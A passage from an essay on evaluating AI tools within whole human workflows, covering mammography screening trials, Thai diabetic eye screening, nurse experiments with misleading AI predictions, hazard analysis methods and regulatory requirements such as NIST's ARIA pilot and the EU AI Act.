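These results are impressive for a tool whose effect could look small in laboratory tests. In a reader study of one commercial system described in *ESR Essentials*, AI raised radiologists' sensitivity (the share of cancers they find) from 83 to 86 per cent and their specificity (the share of healthy women they clear) from 77 to 79 per cent. It's hard to see how anyone could have predicted MASAI's results from figures like these, which don't measure the effect of concentrating radiologists' attention on the riskiest tenth of the images.

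Finding more cancers at screening is useful only if some of them would otherwise have done harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, those diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The new arrangement met the trial's standard for being no worse, which allowed an increase of up to 20 per cent, but the trial did not show that it reduced interval cancers.

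Sensitivity rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent, while specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. The increase in sensitivity looks better than the result for interval cancers partly because of how researchers calculate it. They divide the cancers found at screening by those cancers plus the interval cancers, which gives

338/(338 + 82) and 262/(262 + 93).

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have been found before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive kind of early cancer, which is reassuring, and longer follow-up would help settle the question.

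### One AI, seventeen workflows

MASAI compared two complete ways of working, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the scores, the marks or the second readings. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, because it used one AI system on one group of women in Aberdeen to examine what would happen under different arrangements. Two radiologists read the mammograms of 10,889 women as usual while the AI analysed them in the background. If the AI suggested a recall and the radiologists had not, people reviewed the mammograms again. They did this for 1,345 women, recalled 55 and found 11 cancers that the normal process had missed.

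The researchers then used the recorded decisions to calculate the results of 17 other workflows. Four of them show how much the results could differ.

| What the AI does | Cancers found | Women recalled | Readings by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts a second look at cases that radiologists cleared | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| Replaces the second reader when it agrees with the first that there is no need for a recall | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
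| Does both | +10.4% | −0.8% | Up to −31% |
| Replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first | One fewer | −5.8% | −44% |

The AI was the same program in every row, though the researchers set it to be more or less cautious in different workflows. It could help a manager save time or find more cancers, but each goal required a different workflow.

The changes in recalls and readings in the third row are almost exactly the sums of those in the first two, as they would be in what Levins called a composed system, whose parts behave the same way in any arrangement. The researchers built that behaviour into the calculation. Only the second look happened in real life, and the simulated radiologists could not become careless from expecting the AI to catch their mistakes, or more alert from having fewer images to read. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

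Real programmes have also reported gains. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after a Danish programme adopted AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings and recalls fell by about 20 per cent. In Germany, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither was a randomised trial. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools MASAI with two other prospective studies but advises against using the average, because the studies addressed different questions. One replaced a radiologist with AI, and another added AI to a single reader.

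### Eye clinics that could not turn off the lights

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if treatment comes too late. In Thailand, nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the images to specialists, and results could take up to ten weeks. Google developed a model that could give results within minutes. In a 2019 test on more than 25,000 images from the Thai screening programme, it detected 97 per cent of the cases that needed a referral, compared with 74 per cent for the human graders. It raised only slightly more false alarms than they did.

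Emma Beede and colleagues at Google then watched nurses use the system in 11 clinics and published their findings in 2020. Of the first 1,838 images, the system rejected 21 per cent as too poor to grade. Only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken, and pupils stay small in a bright room, which makes it harder to take a good photograph. The earlier test had included only gradable images, so it did not measure this problem.

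The organisation made the consequences of each rejection worse. Under the study's original rules, a patient with an ungradable image had to see a specialist at another hospital, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong. Some patients could not easily take the time off or pay for the journey, and some nurses discouraged people from taking part. The clinics also had to send the images over slow internet connections. When one clinic lost its connection for two hours, it screened about 100 people instead of the usual 200.

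The researchers changed the rules so that a specialist would look at an ungradable image before anyone sent the patient away. In 2022 Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported results for 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The model detected 91.4 per cent of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8 per cent for the specialists who checked the images, and had about the same rate of false alarms. Much of that study took place while Beede and colleagues were recording the nurses' difficulties. The model was therefore accurate in real clinics while the work around it was going badly.

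### What ambulance crews expect

In *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) explicitly apply distributed cognition to AI in emergency medicine. They interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians about the technology they use and what they would want or fear from AI. No tool was deployed, so the study has no results for either a component or the whole system, but it suggests what to look for in a deployment.

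The crews coordinate through situational awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Each member needs a somewhat different picture of the situation, but the pictures have to overlap enough for people to help without being asked. The clinicians worried that AI could interfere with this. They also worried about its reliability, privacy, legal responsibility and their professional autonomy. Hou and colleagues warn that paramedics may notice fewer subtle changes if an AI monitors the patient's vital signs for them. They also think an AI that recommends one step at a time could weaken a crew's sense of how the patient's condition is likely to change.

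Suppose an AI tool replaces an alarm that everyone in the ambulance can hear with a message on one paramedic's screen. The message may be more accurate than the alarm, but the second paramedic no longer knows to reach for the oxygen. In Hutchins's terms, the change has narrowed that person's horizon of observation. A test with one calm paramedic would probably not reveal this problem. Hou and colleagues cite an experiment in which paramedics under stress still carried out well-practised checklist steps in a simulated cardiac case, but their communication and their memory of the case got worse.

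Interviews can identify a danger but can't establish how often it will occur. Clinicians' opinions may also be too favourable. All 36 AI Consult users who answered Penda's survey said that it improved the quality of their care, but the later trial did not show a benefit to patients' health.

### Was it the model or the work?

Some tools disappoint simply because they were never as good as their tests suggested. Wilson, Natali and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, argue that clinical AI needs more testing with real users in real workflows. But one of their examples is a review of about 2,200 papers on machine learning for covid-19, which found that none of the models it identified was fit for clinical use. The models had flawed methods or biased data, which better teamwork would not have fixed.

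Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making*, describe a mistake that is particularly easy to make. Developers often give a model a laboratory result as though it were available when the nurse took the sample. The stored data assign both to the same moment, but on the ward the result may arrive hours later. The model scores well because it uses information that would not yet be available in practice. A more careful component test would expose this without involving any doctors.

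Data can also change after a good test. In Aberdeen, the AI suggested a recall for 14.6 per cent of women, compared with 13.0 per cent in an earlier study at the same centre with the same threshold. A software update to the X-ray machines may have caused the increase. The supplier had recommended recalibrating the system, but the hospital had no time to do it. A session that timed out after 30 minutes had a larger effect, because it kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the AI.

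To distinguish a poor model from a poor fit with the work, researchers need to keep either the model or the work fixed while the other changes. Comparing CAD with MASAI doesn't allow this, because the software, the countries and the reading arrangements all differed. CAD's many false marks were a weakness of the software itself, and a developer could have found them by testing it on stored images with a realistic share from healthy women. Comparing the same radiologists with and without CAD gives better, though not conclusive, evidence that the software changed how people worked.

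Penda's silent warnings are more informative. At first, clinicians who could see the warnings left about as many problems unresolved as those who could not, even though the model found problems in both groups. Later, the clinicians who could see them resolved many more, with the same underlying model in the same clinics. A weak model can't explain that change, although better instructions to the model may explain some of it. The Aberdeen calculations also hold the images fixed, but they leave out human reactions, so they show only the effect of the workflow's rules.

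The Thai clinics don't fit neatly under either explanation. The photographs were unfamiliar data in the sense that the earlier test had excluded images like them. But they were poor partly because the nurses had bright rooms and long queues. Training a model to read darker photographs could fix this, and so could hanging a curtain to darken the room. In these clinics, the share of errors that the AI detects, *d* in the formula at the start of this section, depended on the room as well as the AI.

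## How can the whole decision system be evaluated, and what can component tests still show?

The oldest way to study a whole decision system is to watch it at work. Hutchins did this on the *Palau* using cognitive ethnography, which means recording people at work and tracing how information moves between them and their tools. Anyone who spent a morning in one of the Thai eye clinics could have noticed that it was too bright, which Google could not have learned from stored photographs.

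Two observers may notice different things, so Ann Blandford and Dominic Furniss developed a structured method of observation called DiCoT (Distributed Cognition for Teamwork). Vatral, Biswas and colleagues (2022) list its five themes in *Using the DiCoT framework for integrated multimodal analysis in mixed-reality training environments*: the flow of information, the tools, the physical layout, the relations between people, and how the system changes over time. The analyst uses eighteen principles to decide what to look for. One is the horizon of observation, and another concerns "information hubs", where several channels of information meet. On a hospital ward, an analyst might find that everyone relies on the whiteboard but a new AI tool sends its warnings somewhere else.

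DiCoT requires a lot of manual coding and knowledge of the work being studied, and its results are mostly qualitative. Vatral and colleagues tried to automate some of the analysis in a small study of nursing students, who treated a manikin whose vital signs changed in response to their actions. Video, speech and eye-tracking data could show where a student was looking and when, but a person still had to judge whether the student was looking in the right place.

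Observers are good at noticing when a warning reaches the wrong person. But a few weeks on one ward won't show them how often this harms a patient, and they will probably miss the rare emergencies in which staff most need to adapt.

### Giving people an AI that is sometimes badly wrong

Testers can deliberately include rare AI mistakes. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes one such method, Joint Activity Testing. People work through a range of difficult cases with an AI that does well on some, poorly on others and very badly on a few. The testers then analyse each group separately.

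They used it in an experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. The study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025, according to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025). Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive care cases and rated their concern for the patient from 1 to 10. Participants who performed better gave higher ratings to patients who were having an emergency and lower ratings to the others.

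The four conditions were no AI, a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, a display of vital signs on which the AI had marked the relevant data, and both the prediction and the marks. Compared with having no AI, participants did 53 to 67 per cent better when the predictions were most correct and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. Adding the marks to the predictions made no significant difference, and the marks alone had a similar but weaker effect.

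The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses found easy by themselves, so testing each separately would have suggested a good partnership. But when those cases came with a misleading prediction, participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. In terms of the formula for a team's accuracy, only the human would get many cases right (*h*), but the chance of rejecting wrong advice (*q*) was low. Further analysis suggested that participants could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong, so Morey and colleagues don't attribute the results to laziness or a conscious decision to leave the work to the AI.

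An average would have hidden most of this. Take the midpoints of the two ranges, a gain of 60 per cent and a loss of 108 per cent, and suppose that the AI is at its worst in one case out of 20 and at its best in the rest. The average change is then

0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 108 ≈ 52 per cent better.

A hospital that saw only this figure would have no reason to worry about the twentieth patient.

Almost all the participants were students, and they rated records without a colleague to ask or a patient to check on. On a ward, a nurse who underestimates a problem may get another chance when the next alarm sounds. The experiment is strong evidence about reliance on predictions, but weaker evidence about how a whole ward would cope.

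Morey and colleagues report that all of their joint tests, in several fields, revealed significant vulnerabilities in technology that had looked impressive on its own. But they invented the method, and a test that deliberately includes the AI's worst mistakes will nearly always find a vulnerability. To know how much a vulnerability matters, a hospital also has to know how often such mistakes happen.

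Joint tests are slow and expensive, and planning them takes expertise. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers a cheaper first check, a list of fourteen heuristics that a reviewer scores from 1 (clearly violated) to 5 (clearly applied). Three concern human adaptability: the technology should be no more assertive than necessary, it should defer to people, and its involvement should be adjustable. Thirteen practitioners tried the list on two technologies each. Their comments improved the wording, but nobody has shown that higher-scoring designs lead to better decisions.

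### Breaking something on purpose

Giving people wrong advice tests whether they can resist it. To test whether they can change how they work, testers have to disturb the system partway through, as the researchers did when they updated Marvin mid-game. Simulators suit this well because every team can face the same failure at the same moment.

One way to measure recovery is to add up how far performance falls below its normal level, and for how long:

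loss = ∫ (*P*₀ − *P*(*t*)) d*t*,

where *P*₀ is normal performance and *P*(*t*) is performance at time *t* after the disturbance. Suppose two teams normally answer 90 per cent of alarms in time. When the alarm display fails, the first team drops to 40 per cent and climbs steadily back to normal over 20 minutes, for a loss of 50 × 20/2 = 500. The second drops only to 80 per cent but stays there for two hours, for a loss of 10 × 120 = 1,200. Someone who looked only at the lowest point would prefer the second team. Someone who looked only at the total would prefer the first, even though a patient could die during those 20 minutes, so testers should report both.

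A simulation can include only the disturbances that somebody thought of. It may also lack the things that people would use to cope. In an example from Naikar and colleagues, an imaginary ambulance driver escapes across a golf course, which would be impossible in a simulator that didn't include the course. A particular failure can surprise a team only once. If the team copes better the second time, it may just have learned a new routine, so an outsider should choose some of the disturbances and keep them secret.

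### Trials of whole workflows

A randomised trial of a whole workflow, such as the MASAI trial, is the best way to find out whether a change helps patients, because its results include the effects of interactions that nobody predicted. But it usually can't show which part of the change helped.

Such trials also need to be large. A nurse can't easily use an alert for one patient and ignore it for the next, so a hospital would normally randomise whole wards. Patients on the same ward tend to have similar results, which reduces the information that each extra patient provides. If each ward has *n* patients and the correlation between patients on the same ward is *ρ*, the number of patients needed grows by a factor of

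1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*.

With 20 wards, 200 patients on each and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is about 5, so the trial's 4,000 patients provide about as much information as 800 independent ones. If nothing unusual happens during the trial, the results will also show very little about adaptivity.

Randomising people within a simulation is cheaper, but small studies often give imprecise results. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians with an AI assistant did not differ significantly from the AI alone (odds ratio 1.24, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 3.44). The interval is so wide that the physicians could have been much better or much worse than the AI. There was also weak evidence that the assistant helped less when workload was higher (*P* = 0.08), which would matter to busy clinics if a larger study confirmed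 it.

Many studies of AI at work don't involve the workers. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* reviewed 28 reports, most of them from 2026, and found that 17 collected evidence involving nurses, nursing assistants, nurse educators or nursing students. Only seven of those 17 concerned clinical or operational work.

### Safety as a matter of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a method that can be used before the system exists. Her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. An accident happens when nobody enforces the necessary limits on how the system's parts behave and interact, which can occur even if every part works as designed.

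STPA, the hazard analysis based on this model, has four steps. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller gets. They then ask how each control action could be unsafe, and what could cause each unsafe action.

An action can be unsafe in four ways. A ward alert might fail to appear when a patient needs help, or it might appear for a healthy patient and draw the nurse away from a sick one. It might also come too late, after the nurse has finished the round, or stay on the screen too long and hide the next alert. A very accurate model could still cause the last two problems.

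Analysts also ask what each controller believes about the process, because someone with a mistaken belief may take a dangerous action that seems sensible. The officers of the *Royal Majesty*, for example, trusted a steady chart.

STPA can uncover a bad interaction on paper, but it doesn't estimate how often that interaction will happen. It also depends on the diagram, which may show who is supposed to control what but omit the informal help people give one another.

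### How a hospital could test a new alert

These methods work best in combination. Suppose a hospital is considering a tool that warns nurses when a patient is getting worse. The hospital first writes down the purpose, such as treating every seriously ill patient within 15 minutes, and which changes should not stop the ward from achieving it. It then chooses its measures before collecting any data, because testing ten independent measures at the usual 5 per cent level would give a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent chance of at least one "significant" result even if the tool had no effect.

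| Step | What the hospital does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Stored records | Runs the tool alone on old cases, with each laboratory result appearing only when the ward received it | Share of deteriorating patients detected; false alarms per shift |
| Observation | Watches the ward for two weeks | Who notices each problem, who acts, and which informal checks the tool might remove |
| Joint test | Gives nurses cases in which the tool is right, unhelpful or badly wrong | How often they accept right advice and reject wrong advice |
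| Simulation | Changes something halfway through a simulated shift | Time to notice, patients missed, time to recover |
| Introduction | Gives the tool to wards in random order | Harm to patients, response times, workload |

In the simulation, only half the teams have the tool. Partway through, laboratory results start arriving two hours late, and nobody tells the teams. The figures below are invented and show the percentage of patients treated in time.

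| | Normal shift | Late results |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 90 | 70 |
| Without the tool | 80 | 75 |

The tool raises performance by 10 points on a normal shift and lowers it by 5 when results are late. Its effect on the ward's ability to cope with this disturbance is

(70 − 90) − (75 − 80) = −15 points.

The hospital might still buy the tool if late results are rare. But it could first ask the developer to display the age of each result, and then run the simulation again. It should also simulate other disturbances, such as the tool stopping producing results without an error message.

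For the last step, *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* suggests measuring workload, alert burden, overrides, safety and equity as well as response times. In eight of the ten studies of AI-enabled systems it reviewed, any action on the model's output went through nursing professionals, so their response to the output was a crucial part of the result. *NAIL-G*, a framework for nurses' use of AI, adds the number of near-miss reports and the time taken to deal with each problem.

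Some of these measures are hard to interpret by themselves. Nurses may report more near misses because the ward has become more dangerous or because they feel safer reporting them. If nurses rarely override the tool, the tool may be very good, or they may have stopped thinking about its advice. The joint test helps distinguish these two explanations for rare overrides, because the hospital knows which advice in the test was wrong.

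### A missing variable or a missing measurement?

Several recent proposals try to make the evaluation of whole systems more systematic. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, start from the standard definition of risk as a set of accident scenarios (*s*), each with a likelihood (*f*) and consequences (*c*). They add a variable for "socio-technical alignment":

*R* = *STA* × {⟨*s*ᵢ, *f*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ⟩}.

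*STA* lies between 0 and 2. A value below 1 means the technology, the operators and the organisation fit together well enough to reduce risk, and a value above 1 means a poor fit increases it.

Flehmig and colleagues apply the idea to a system for refuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI predicts whether leaking hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, which gives operators a chance to act before an automatic emergency shutdown. Engineers could add one component that monitors the AI and another that checks its input. The researchers point out that these additions could complicate the operators' task and produce conflicting information, even though both would typically count as improvements in a conventional analysis.

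The concern is reasonable, but the equation has problems. It applies a single multiplier to every scenario, although better training might reduce the risk in one and not in another. The upper limit of 2 also implies that even terrible organisation can at most double the risk, and the paper gives no evidence for that. Flehmig and colleagues say that their case study does not validate the variable and that choosing and weighting its ingredients will be difficult.

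The standard definition can already express their example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI misses 10 per cent of dangerous leaks and operators ignore 10 per cent of its warnings. The early response then fails for

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 19 per cent of leaks.

If the new components halve the AI's misses but confuse operators so much that they ignore 20 per cent of warnings, it fails for

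0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 24 per cent.

The analyst can see this without another variable, but needs to measure how operators respond to the new design. Flehmig and colleagues accept that the usual equation can include such effects, but worry that people will overlook them. An explicit variable might remind people to consider these effects, though a joint test would measure them.

### Scenarios from real work

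Another difficulty is that tests built around one workplace are hard to compare with tests from another. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026), by Choong, Greene and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Carnegie Mellon University, addresses this by proposing a standard way of turning real uses of AI into test scenarios.

Interviews with 17 experts from American financial services used a worksheet that covers the use, the sector, the users, the intended outcomes, the expected benefits and harms, and the measures of success. The users include people who never interact with the system, such as a loan applicant whose file an AI summarises. The experts described six uses, including reports of suspicious transactions and support for call centres. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, expanded these into 107 scenarios in three steps, and people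 checked its output after each step.

This should make evaluations easier to repeat and compare. But Choong and colleagues have not yet tested their scenario-judging checklist with experts in the field, and they did not use the scenarios to evaluate a system. They also point out that a bank seldom learns whether a report of suspicious activity helped the police. Even with a realistic scenario, the bank still wouldn't know whether the AI had made its reports more useful to them.

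### Measures of fit for military AI

The proposal closest to distributed cognition comes from the US Army War College. In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) argues that AI redistributes thinking among commanders, staff and machines, and that evaluators should assess how well the whole arrangement fits its environment. Past reliability is a poor guide to a plan for a battle that has never happened. The plan's success or failure may not reflect its quality either, partly because of luck.

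Pfaff suggests thirteen measures in three groups. Representational fit covers how accurately the system shows the situation, how easily it takes in new kinds of data, how well it detects anomalies, whether it shows uncertainty, and whether people understand the result. It also covers whether the system can work without using too much power or revealing itself to the enemy. Inference fit covers whether the explanations that people and machines come up with are plausible, consistent, suited to the current situation, and helpful to a commander making a decision. Output and adaptability fit covers the quality of decisions, how well the system learns from feedback, and whether it reconsiders its plans and goals.

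Staff would score all the measures again in each cycle of decisions and track the changes. This improves on a single test before deployment, because adaptivity is about change over time. But a falling score could mean either that the staff are adapting badly or that the enemy has become harder to understand. To tell which, an evaluator would need another team facing the same situation, which is possible in an exercise but hardly in a war.

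Most of the measures also depend on human judgement, and Pfaff does not set pass marks for the measures or report a trial of them. One of the most precise measures is the F1-score for detecting anomalies, which combines the share of a model's alarms that are correct with the share of real anomalies it finds. An engineer can calculate it by testing the model alone.

### What official bodies ask for

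Medical device regulators have accepted the principle of testing people and AI together. *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*, published by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) in January 2025, sets out ten guiding principles. The seventh calls for assessing "the performance of the human-AI team, rather than just the device in isolation". It mentions the clinical workflow, users' skills, overreliance and foreseeable misuse. American, Canadian and British regulators had already agreed on a principle about the human-AI team in 2021 (MHRA, *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices*, 2024).

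The principles are a "call to action", so they don't specify how many users a manufacturer must test or how well those users must do. The tenth principle covers monitoring the model's performance after deployment. A manufacturer could follow it carefully and still not notice that nurses had stopped reading the alerts. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), an April draft, extends the work to the whole life of a device.

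NIST has gone further in trying out methods. Its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) tests an application at three levels: with fixed prompts, with "red teamers" who try to make it break its rules, and with ordinary users in realistic conditions. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot with seven applications from five organisations. The tasks were to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan a meal and plan a journey. NIST (2025) gives these example scores for validity and reliability on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk.

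| Application and task | Fixed prompts | Red team | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, journey | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Someone who had only the fixed prompts would have worried too little about A and B and too much about C. The prompts themselves may be part of the reason. One of the eight for the meal planner asked for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better", which few people want. The scores for red teamers and ordinary users also include their own opinions, but the pattern remains when only the expert annotators' ratings are counted. C then falls from 6.30 with fixed prompts to 3.56 with ordinary users, and A rises from 0.72 to 3.06. NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, because they did different tasks.

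The pilot shows that the level of testing can change how an application is judged. But its field tests involved one person and one chatbot, with no colleagues, organisation or disturbance halfway through. NIST published a manual for planning such evaluations in September 2026. The month before, UMBC (2026) announced that NIST wanted comments on a four-stage framework for tests that organisations can adapt to their own risks.

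Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, override it and stop it. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

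Morey and colleagues object that the article calls for human oversight without examining how AI affects human decisions. This is slightly unfair, because the article mentions overreliance. But it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and the experiment by Morey and colleagues suggests that being able to override an AI is of little use to people who can't tell when it is wrong. Requiring two overseers helps less if both have seen the same misleading output.

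### When a component test is enough

Component tests are still useful. A developer can run a model on 25,000 stored images overnight and repeat the test after every update. By comparison, the nurse experiment needed 462 people to produce about 4,600 assessments. Component test results are also easier to compare, because developers can test every model on the same cases.

Component tests can rule a part out. If a tool detects only 20 per cent of errors, it can't warn clinicians about more than 20 per cent, however good the training and the screen design are. A hospital that needs to prevent half of its errors through such warnings can reject the tool without a trial. But a high detection rate wouldn't show that the tool would meet that target in use.

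Component tests are also useful after the whole system fails a test. If nurses miss deteriorating patients in a simulation, testing each part is the quickest way to find out whether the tool failed to detect them, the alert arrived late or the nurses ignored it.

A component test can be enough by itself only if the part has a stable interface, the tester states the assumptions about use, and the other parts respond to the output in a known way. An interface is stable if the part receives the same kinds of input and passes on its output in the same form as in the test. Simon's nearly decomposable systems can be studied piece by piece under these conditions. For example, an airline can check a booklet of speed cards against the manufacturer's tables, because the printed numbers don't depend on who reads them. This check doesn't show whether pilots open the booklet at the right page.

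A simple bound shows why the assumptions matter. If *A* stands for "the assumptions hold", then

P(failure) ≤ P(failure given *A*) + P(not *A*).

Suppose a tool fails in 1 per cent of cases when the assumptions hold, and they don't hold in 5 per cent of cases. The upper bound on the overall failure rate is then 6 per cent. Halving the tool's failure rate lowers the bound to 5.5 per cent, while halving the share of cases outside the assumptions lowers it to 3.5 per cent. In this situation, the hospital would do better to study how people use the tool than to buy a more accurate one.

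An alert for nurses rarely meets these conditions, because nurses change how they work once they have it. A program that sorts images into two queues by itself comes closer to meeting them, as does an AI agent that repairs software.

### Are system tests too costly, local and short-lived?

A trial of a whole workflow may take years, by which time the model is out of date, and the results may apply only to the hospital that ran it. These are good objections to running a large trial for every new tool. A hospital can partly answer them by starting with cheap tests. It should test models on stored data and reject the weak ones, use STPA or a list of heuristics to find obvious problems, and save joint tests and trials for tools whose mistakes could do serious harm.

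Component test results can also be limited to one place and a short period, as the unexpected rise in the AI's recall suggestions in Aberdeen showed. The explanation for a system test's results is often the part that applies best elsewhere. Other clinics may not match Penda's results, but they can all learn from its trouble with the timing of warnings.

Frequent updates are also a reason to test people and AI together more often, because even a more accurate AI can make a team perform worse, as the update to Marvin did. A hospital could keep a small set of joint test cases and have a few nurses work through some of them after each major update. This would miss subtle changes but could catch a large one within days. Morey and colleagues say that fixing the failures found in a test is never enough, because every test misses some. They would focus on helping people recognise and recover from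 unexpected failures.

### Who is responsible when the system fails?

If adaptivity is a property of the whole system, failure may seem to be one too, and then perhaps no particular person is responsible for it. Pfaff describes this problem for military commanders, whom the current standard holds responsible for what they should have known. Applied strictly, that standard could discourage them from using any system they can't fully understand. If the army relaxes it to cover only what they can know, an opaque machine can become an excuse for human failure.

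The danger is real, but explaining a failure is a different task from deciding who should answer for it, and a good explanation usually makes that decision easier. Leveson's diagrams show who had the power to prevent each problem and what information they had. If a nurse misses an alert, the investigation might find that a manager had given her too many patients, the supplier knew about the false alarms, and nobody had made time to recalibrate the tool. The hospital then has more people to question, and may still conclude that the nurse was careless.

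*NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* recommends that hospitals name the people responsible for overseeing AI-related decisions and not hold nurses solely accountable for the AI system's limits. Hospitals should settle both before introducing a tool, because afterwards everyone has a reason to blame someone else. They also need a log of what appeared on the screen and when. Without one, an investigator in a case like the infant's death at Penda can't fairly blame either the clinician or the people who built and ran the tool.
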